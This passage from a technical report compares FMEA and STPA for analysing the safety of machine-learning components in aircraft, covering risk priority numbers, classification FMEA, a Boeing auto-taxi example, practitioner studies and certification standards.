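| Missing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
| Incorrect | Wrong normalisation or scaling, which can distort relationships in the data | Automated feature engineering |
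| Too little | Inadequate feature engineering, which can make the model perform worse | Records of every transformation |

Feature engineering means computing useful quantities from the raw data. The first control fits its cause, but the second does not. Suppose the developers divide each pixel's brightness by 255 before training, but the programmers of the onboard software forget to do so. The network's inputs in flight are then 255 times too large. Automated feature engineering would not reveal this error, but running one stored image through both programs and comparing the resulting pixel values would. The third control helps someone reconstruct what went wrong but doesn't improve the features. An aircraft developer could reuse most of the template's causes but would have to check whether each control addresses its cause.

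The choice of steps also affects what the team finds. The 2025 template has no separate step for labelling and covers it only briefly, under data cleaning. Yet in Torc's online presentation of the method, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Krzysztof Pennar of Torc used labelling to explain why the method is worth the effort. He said that when a network fails, engineers tend to prescribe more training data, although the data may be adequate and the fault may be a systematic labelling error. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for constructing the correct answers and an initial "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.

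The 2025 paper is conceptual, and its examples do not come from a completed analysis. By June of that year Torc had spent several months trying the method on a real model. The 2026 paper illustrates the new steps with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. Neither paper compares networks developed with and without the worksheet, so there is no measure yet of how many errors it prevents.

### The risk priority number

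A template with dozens of rows needs some way to decide which to deal with first. Schmitt and colleagues use the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The team scores each factor from 1 to 10, and 10 is always the worst. A detection score of 1 means the controls will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means they almost certainly won't.

A labelling mistake that could make an aircraft land short of the runway, but is rare and moderately hard to catch, might score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 for severity, occurrence and detection. A rounding error that makes the runway outline flicker on the display might score 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. The two failures get the same priority, though the labelling mistake could kill people and the flicker is a nuisance. If better label checks cut the labelling mistake's detection score to 2, its total would drop to 40 and it would rank well below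 the flicker.

The RPN is flawed because it multiplies three scores that are only ranks. The criticality number in the 1980 military standard also multiplies its factors, but those are rates, fractions and hours, for which multiplication makes sense. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If an occurrence score of 2 stands for one case in a million and 10 for one in ten, the second failure is 100,000 times as frequent, but its score is only five times as high. The three scores can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products, so unrelated failures often tie.

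The car industry has largely accepted this criticism. According to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the American and German industry associations published a joint handbook in 2019 that replaced the RPN with "Action Priority", which the team looks up in a table of score combinations. Schmitt and colleagues cite a 2022 edition of the handbook but keep an RPN column in their template.

Civil aviation avoids the problem by giving each severity class its own probability limit, so one factor cannot offset another. On the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes, landing short with multiple deaths would be Catastrophic and the flicker at most Minor, which makes the limit for landing short a million times stricter. Changes to the flicker or the label checks do not relax that limit. Detection is not scored, and it matters only if it changes what happens to the aircraft. Daedalean, for example, rated wrong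 guidance Major if undetected and Minor if detected.

The classes apply to effects on the aircraft, though, and a mislabelled picture has no such effect by itself. The analyst has to trace it through the network's output to a failure condition and assign that condition's severity to the row. Paul Schmitt said at Torc's event that severity scores likewise come from the analysis of the whole system. For a landing network, most of the rows would then have the same severity, because bad labels, bad splits and bad rounding can all lead to undetected wrong guidance. The ranking would depend on occurrence and detection, which the team has to estimate without much evidence.

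### Whether two teams would give the same scores

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reviews general criticisms of FMEA. Teams often find failure modes and causes by brainstorming, which makes the results subjective. The problem is worse for new technology with no record of failures, because the analysis becomes speculative. Both criticisms apply to a runway network, since few people have counted how often labellers mark the wrong threshold.

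Published figures on how closely teams agree when scoring a machine-learning process are hard to find. Schmitt and colleagues did not have two teams score the same development process. Their second paper introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. This suggests that users had trouble agreeing on scores, but it doesn't show how much their scores differed.

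Small disagreements matter when the scores are multiplied. If one team gives a row 8, 4 and 5, the RPN is 160. If another gives it 9, 5 and 6, the RPN is 270, almost 70% higher, although the teams differ by only one point on each score. A developer could have two teams score the same twenty rows independently, which would take perhaps a day and show whether the ranking depends on who does the scoring.

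### Classification FMEA

Process rows are good for finding causes but are much less useful for deciding which wrong answers matter. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo in Canada worked on that question with a colleague for driverless cars. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes their method, classification FMEA, as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models.

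Czarnecki finds the failure modes with a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against the network's predictions. Each cell that pairs a true class with a wrong prediction is a failure mode. The matrix gives a complete list of failure modes for the chosen classes, which analyzing the network's parts cannot provide.

He also allows the network to give a vague answer when it is uncertain. In his example, the true classes are pedestrian, cyclist and other (background). The network can answer with one of these, with "pedestrian or cyclist", or with "any", which rules nothing out. Three true classes and five possible answers make 15 cases, of which three are exactly right, five are right but vague, and seven are wrong. The table below shows the five cases for a pedestrian, with illustrative effects.

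| Network's answer | Accuracy | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Right | It yields correctly |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | Right but vague | It leaves room for both and may slow down more than necessary |
| Any | Right but vague | It stops without need or takes a risk, depending on its driving policy |
| Cyclist | Wrong | It expects the person to move faster and may misjudge the gap |
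| Other | Wrong | It may not brake |

Czarnecki assesses each case by how much it adds to the risk and how much it hinders the car's progress. Both depend on the driving policy, so a change in the planning software can alter a network's FMEA even if the network has not changed.

In one of his cases, the network labels a cow "other". That label is correct in this hierarchy, but a car that treats the cow as background may still hit it. The mistake is in the list of classes, which someone chose before collecting any data. An aircraft detector with classes for aeroplanes, helicopters and drones could have the same problem with a balloon.

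A confusion matrix also gives every miss the same weight. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous close by and harmless far away. They therefore define patterns of errors over time, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the images of a drive. To keep the probability of a crash low, they set limits on how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the error pattern occurs and how often a crash follows. They also require an argument that the patterns cover every hazardous sequence. This approach would suit the landing system, where errors matter more near the ground and a run of bad images matters more than a single one.

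### From roads to aircraft

Most of the data rows carry over to aircraft with little change. Schmitt and colleagues give aerospace examples, such as recordings in which two independent altimeters disagree. Their row on sensor timing applies to any team that labels runway images with positions from satellite navigation. At 70 knots, a clock error of a tenth of a second puts every label 3.6 metres off along the flight path.

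The classification method needs more work to apply to a runway network, which mainly outputs positions. Czarnecki proposes a family of methods that includes one for regression, where the output is a number, and one for object detection. The landing system would need the first and the traffic detector the second. A finite matrix can't list every wrong number, so the analyst again has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. The counterpart to a car's lost progress is an abandoned landing, which is usually safe but uses fuel and time. An aircraft in cruise has no equivalent to pulling over.

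Other parts are specific to road vehicles. Schwalbe explains that safety levels for road vehicles depend on probability, severity and controllability (whether people can still avoid the harm). In aviation, the level normally depends on severity, and the severity class already accounts for the crew's ability to cope.

Car standards also distinguish hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards caused by a system that works as designed but performs inadequately. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that developers often exclude an AI component from rigorous evaluation because the malfunction analysis gave it the lowest rating, although the errors it makes without malfunctioning can still be hazardous. An aviation hazard assessment is less prone to this mistake because it starts from an incorrect output, whatever the cause.

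Aviation differs most from the template in how it handles updates. Schmitt and colleagues recommend regular retraining to keep the model from becoming outdated, and the ability to return to an earlier release. They also advise against learning during operation, because the system could then behave in ways nobody has tested, and current aviation practice agrees. But an aircraft developer can't retrain on a schedule and install the result, since each new set of weights changes the design and needs fresh evidence. Delaying an update can therefore be safer, although the template lists delay only as a failure.

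### A hospital that did not train the model

The buyer of a finished network cannot fill in the development rows. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, write for hospitals in that position. They adopt a method from radiation therapy in which staff map the clinical workflow, perform an FMEA of its steps, trace serious outcomes back with a fault tree, and design quality checks for the largest risks. The model is one component in the workflow, and they note that bad outcomes often come from the workflow rather than from a technical failure.

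At this level, a faulty prediction has three possible causes: hardware failure, an unstable model, or improper input, such as a scan from an unsuitable machine. Wrong labels and a careless data split both fall under model instability. The hospital can't investigate them because, as Mercolli and colleagues observe, vendors seldom disclose much about their models.

It can test for instability, however. Mercolli and colleagues trained a network to outline the liver in scans, using data from 131 patients. The network did well on its test set, but its outline became clearly worse when they made a barely noticeable change to a scan, chosen to increase the error as much as possible. This shows that a good test score does not guarantee a stable model, although nobody expects such a tailored change in a hospital. Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to document such tests and hospitals to run their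 own quality checks.

An airline that buys a landing aid would be in much the same position as the hospital. It could analyse how crews select runways and who updates the database, but only the developer could complete the rows on labelling and splitting the data.

### A clean worksheet has no error rate

Schmitt explained at Torc's event that the method is based on the idea that a quality process should give a quality model. Development assurance levels for aviation software rest on similar reasoning, which is strongest for mistakes that are much easier to prevent than to repair. Assigning airports to the training or test set takes almost no effort before the first flight, but a team that has already trained on all its airports has to fly to new ones to collect test data. A wrong labelling instruction could likewise waste weeks of work.

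The worksheet records whether each step went as planned, which doesn't show how often the resulting network will fail. Two teams could complete the same worksheet and apply every control, yet end up with networks that miss 0.1% and 1% of runways because their data, designs and luck in training differed.

The occurrence scores can't fill the gap, because they measure how often a step in the process goes wrong, not how often the network does. If labellers randomly mislabel 1% of images, the errors may largely cancel out in training. Suppose instead that only 0.1% of images show snow, and all of those are mislabelled in the same way. The error is ten times rarer, but the network may fail on every snowy runway.

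Bodo Seifert of TÜV Rheinland told the same audience that the FMEA doesn't determine how rigorous the development has to be. The hazard analysis has to determine that, and the team must then show separately that it has met the resulting target. For an aircraft, this means testing the finished network on independent images, as in Pai's calculation for the braking system. The process FMEA is still useful because the reliability of the test result depends on the labels and the data split. If the labelling row has no effective control, an assessor has reason to doubt the measured error rate, however many images the team used.

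## Comparing FMEA with system-theoretic process analysis

Each row of an FMEA starts with something going wrong, either in a part or in a step of development. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method that also looks for accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that component failures cause some accidents, while others come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

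An STPA team works from the top down:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. It draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to something and receives feedback about it. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation.
3. It takes each control action and works out when it would be unsafe. The controller might not give it when needed, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
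4. It looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe control action. For example, feedback might be missing, or the controller might have a wrong picture of the situation.

The team turns these scenarios into requirements for the design, the crew's procedures or the tests. STPA has no equivalent of the criticality number.

### An example with Boeing's auto-taxi system

EASA's concept paper also describes an experimental system that Boeing was developing to taxi large airliners. The system listens to the clearance from ground control, reads it back and plans a route. Once the crew has confirmed the route, the system drives the aircraft. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detects obstacles, and Boeing planned to add cameras to classify them. The system stops for an obstacle, follows it or goes around it. The crew monitors the whole process and can take over.

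Boeing used STPA to work out the system's functions. EASA publishes an early control diagram and a table of responsibilities, but no losses, hazards or unsafe control actions. The examples below are illustrative and assume that a neural network classifies the obstacles. The losses are injuries and damage to the aircraft, and the hazard is that the aircraft gets too close to a vehicle. The control action is the braking command from the main program, which Boeing calls the autonomous executive.

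| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The executive does not brake when a baggage cart is in the way |
| Wrongly given | It brakes for a harmless object while the aircraft is crossing an active runway |
| Badly timed | It brakes too late to stop before the cart |
| Wrong duration | It releases the brakes before the cart has cleared the taxiway |

An FMEA of the network would identify one cause of the first unsafe action. The failure mode is that the network labels the cart as harmless debris, perhaps because the training data contained few carts at night. The effect is that the executive doesn't brake. The share of carts mislabelled in tests gives a probability for the failure mode. An STPA team would probably find this scenario too, but might describe it only as "the network gives a wrong label". *UniSTPA* (2025), which proposes an extended method for self-driving cars,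 criticises current methods, including STPA, for treating deep-learning models as black boxes.

The third unsafe action can occur even if the network is right. Suppose a cart drives onto the taxiway and stops 50 metres ahead of an aircraft moving at 30 knots (15.4 metres per second). Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 40 metres, so the aircraft must start braking within two-thirds of a second. The network labels the cart correctly after 0.3 seconds, the executive takes another 0.3 to confirm the label over several images, and the brakes need 0.2 to build up pressure. Each part meets its own specification, but together they take 0.8 seconds, so the aircraft needs 52 metres to stop and hits the cart.

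An FMEA can include a row for late outputs, as EUROCONTROL's did for its trajectory predictor. But the analyst has to choose the maximum acceptable delay, and someone who looks only at the network has no reason to set it below 0.3 seconds. An STPA team starts from the braking command, so it can derive a maximum delay for the whole chain and divide it among the parts.

The pilot is also a controller, and one of the pilot's control actions is taking over from the system. After hundreds of uneventful trips, a pilot might assume that the system has detected the cart and wait for it to brake. A network FMEA tends to include the pilot only in the detection column, as the person who will notice the error, and the hazard table for Daedalean's traffic detector was likewise based on the assumption that pilots stay alert. Boeing's table lists pilots as responsible for understanding the system's intent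 by requesting explanations, but pilots have no reason to request one if they don't doubt the system. An STPA team could require the display to mark every obstacle the system has detected, so that an unmarked cart stands out.

Boeing's table also suggests a scenario that does not involve the network. Pilots have to keep up with notices about temporary changes at the airport, and the airline has to supply current maps, but nobody in the table has the task of passing the notices to the executive. The executive could therefore plan a route along a taxiway that closed that morning, and the crew would have to spot the mistake before confirming the route. An FMEA of the network would miss this, just as it would miss the wrong runway width in Daedalean's database. Boeing expected to revise the control structure as the design matured, so its engineers may have fixed this since.

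### What practitioners thought of the two methods

In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they would use FMEA and STPA for machine learning. All the participants worked on social and ethical risks: eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed each method with the participant for ten minutes. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

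Participants thought both methods would bring structure to work they often did ad hoc. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few already did something similar, but they found that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model. One researcher said a model's functions are hard to list because they have no clear boundaries inside it. For the same reason, an FMEA of a runway network covers the network only as a whole.

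Participants valued system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for starting with the people who could be harmed and for showing how a model fits into a larger decision process. They expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams, and they wanted evidence that it worked before adopting it. STPA did not solve the problem of analyzing a model's interior, because participants also found it hard to draw control loops inside a model.

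These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, who were thinking about harms such as discrimination. Their impressions are better evidence of how easily a software company could adopt each method than of what either method would find in an aircraft.

### Counting what each method finds

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, went on to apply both methods to the same product, a system that generates images from text. They analysed three stages:

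| Stage | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its content filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but this does not show that the methods are equally good, because the lists were illustrative and a failure mode is not the same unit as an unsafe control action. The lead author carried out both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so ideas from one could carry over to the other.

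The kinds of problem each method found are more informative than the totals. With both methods, the team found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones. With STPA, it also found problems between groups of people, such as the group that sets the filtering requirements delivering them too late for the developers to use. The team considered FMEA especially thorough for the steps of a process. An aircraft developer could similarly expect FMEA to suit labelling and data splits, and STPA to suit the handover between the network's developers and the people who design the cockpit display.

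*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the FAA in which specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) applied STPA to real systems. Other teams had already analysed these systems with standard methods, and operators had later discovered flaws in service. Without knowing about those flaws in advance, the specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

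This is good evidence that STPA adds something to current practice, but weaker evidence of how much it adds, because the published findings are mainly survey answers rather than counts of flaws found and missed. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook for the method, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. Most participants believed that STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew how the 737 MAX accidents had happened.

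Standard system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) may not be enough for systems that contain trained models. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development process and the finer functions of the model. DeepSTPA identified hazards that standard STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer.

### Using STPA to define the operating conditions

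STPA could also help developers write a network's operational design domain. If a scenario depends on a condition, such as a wet taxiway or a cart without lights, they can add that condition to the domain and collect images of it. The same conditions would be useful in the causes column of an FMEA.

Published aviation examples of this use are hard to find. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) instead derives the domain for a collision-avoidance system with neural networks from the planned operations, the system's functions, existing standards and a model of an encounter between two aircraft. The model shows that the pilot's response time matters, but the paper sets it to zero seconds, in line with earlier research.

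An STPA team would have good reason to question that value, because even a correct instruction is unsafe if the pilot follows it too late. A pilot who starts a 1,500-foot-per-minute climb five seconds late will be about 125 feet lower than the system assumes.

### Probabilities, effort and judgement

STPA is difficult to use on its own in certification, mainly because it yields no probabilities, which the authorities still require. In the auto-taxi example, it gives a limit of two-thirds of a second but doesn't estimate how often the system will exceed it.

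Some participants in the FAA project did not consider this a weakness. One argued that putting a number on human performance is misleading, and participants also saw STPA as a way to assess new technology with no failure history. The argument against numbers is convincing for a pilot's reliance on the system, because any rate would be little more than a guess, but it is less convincing for a neural network, because developers can measure how often it is wrong.

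Engineers can also combine the methods. If the STPA team allows the network 0.2 seconds of the braking chain's response time, the FMEA analyst can define a "late" output as one that takes longer. Tests on the aircraft's computer can then measure how often outputs are late.

STPA also takes a lot of work. A system with 50 control actions requires 200 checks in the third step alone, and each unsafe control action can have several scenarios. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in UK airspace, produced so many unsafe control actions that the team had to extend the method to manage them. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a team needs an expert facilitator, a role that typically takes years of experience on large projects.

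A small analysis can still be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known about them from the start. Language models may also save some time. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (2025) presents one that extracts losses, hazards and constraints from a description of the planned operations. This helps with the first step, but the number of items to check grows mostly in the third and fourth steps.

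The result of an STPA also depends on the analyst. If a team leaves the airline's map supplier out of the control diagram, it won't examine what happens when the supplier sends an old map. Rismani and colleagues warn that false assumptions about the system make both FMEA and STPA incomplete or inaccurate.

### STPA in civil aviation practice

The SAE committee behind ARP4754 and ARP4761 has drafted a document, AIR6913, on using STPA alongside those two guides. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, reported that 80 of the committee's 114 voting members voted in a March 2025 ballot, 48 for the draft and 32 against. This was 12 votes short of the required 75%. Every opponent had proposed wording they would accept, and the committee was meeting monthly to work through the comments. The draft treats STPA as a supplement, so an applicant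 would still need the usual analyses even if the draft passes.

Other bodies have published general guidance sooner. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) explains STPA to safety experts, and SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) covers uses from defence programmes to online maps. Neither is specific to aircraft certification.

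The FAA had taught STPA in its internal certification classes for six years by the 2024 evaluation. But according to Thomas and Van Houdt, it had no guidance for applicants who wanted to base a submission on STPA, and its criteria for reviewing such a submission were not specific enough. Participants also noted that companies have little reason to show regulators what they find with STPA, because new concerns can lengthen approval. An applicant might therefore use STPA to improve a design but submit only the FMEA.
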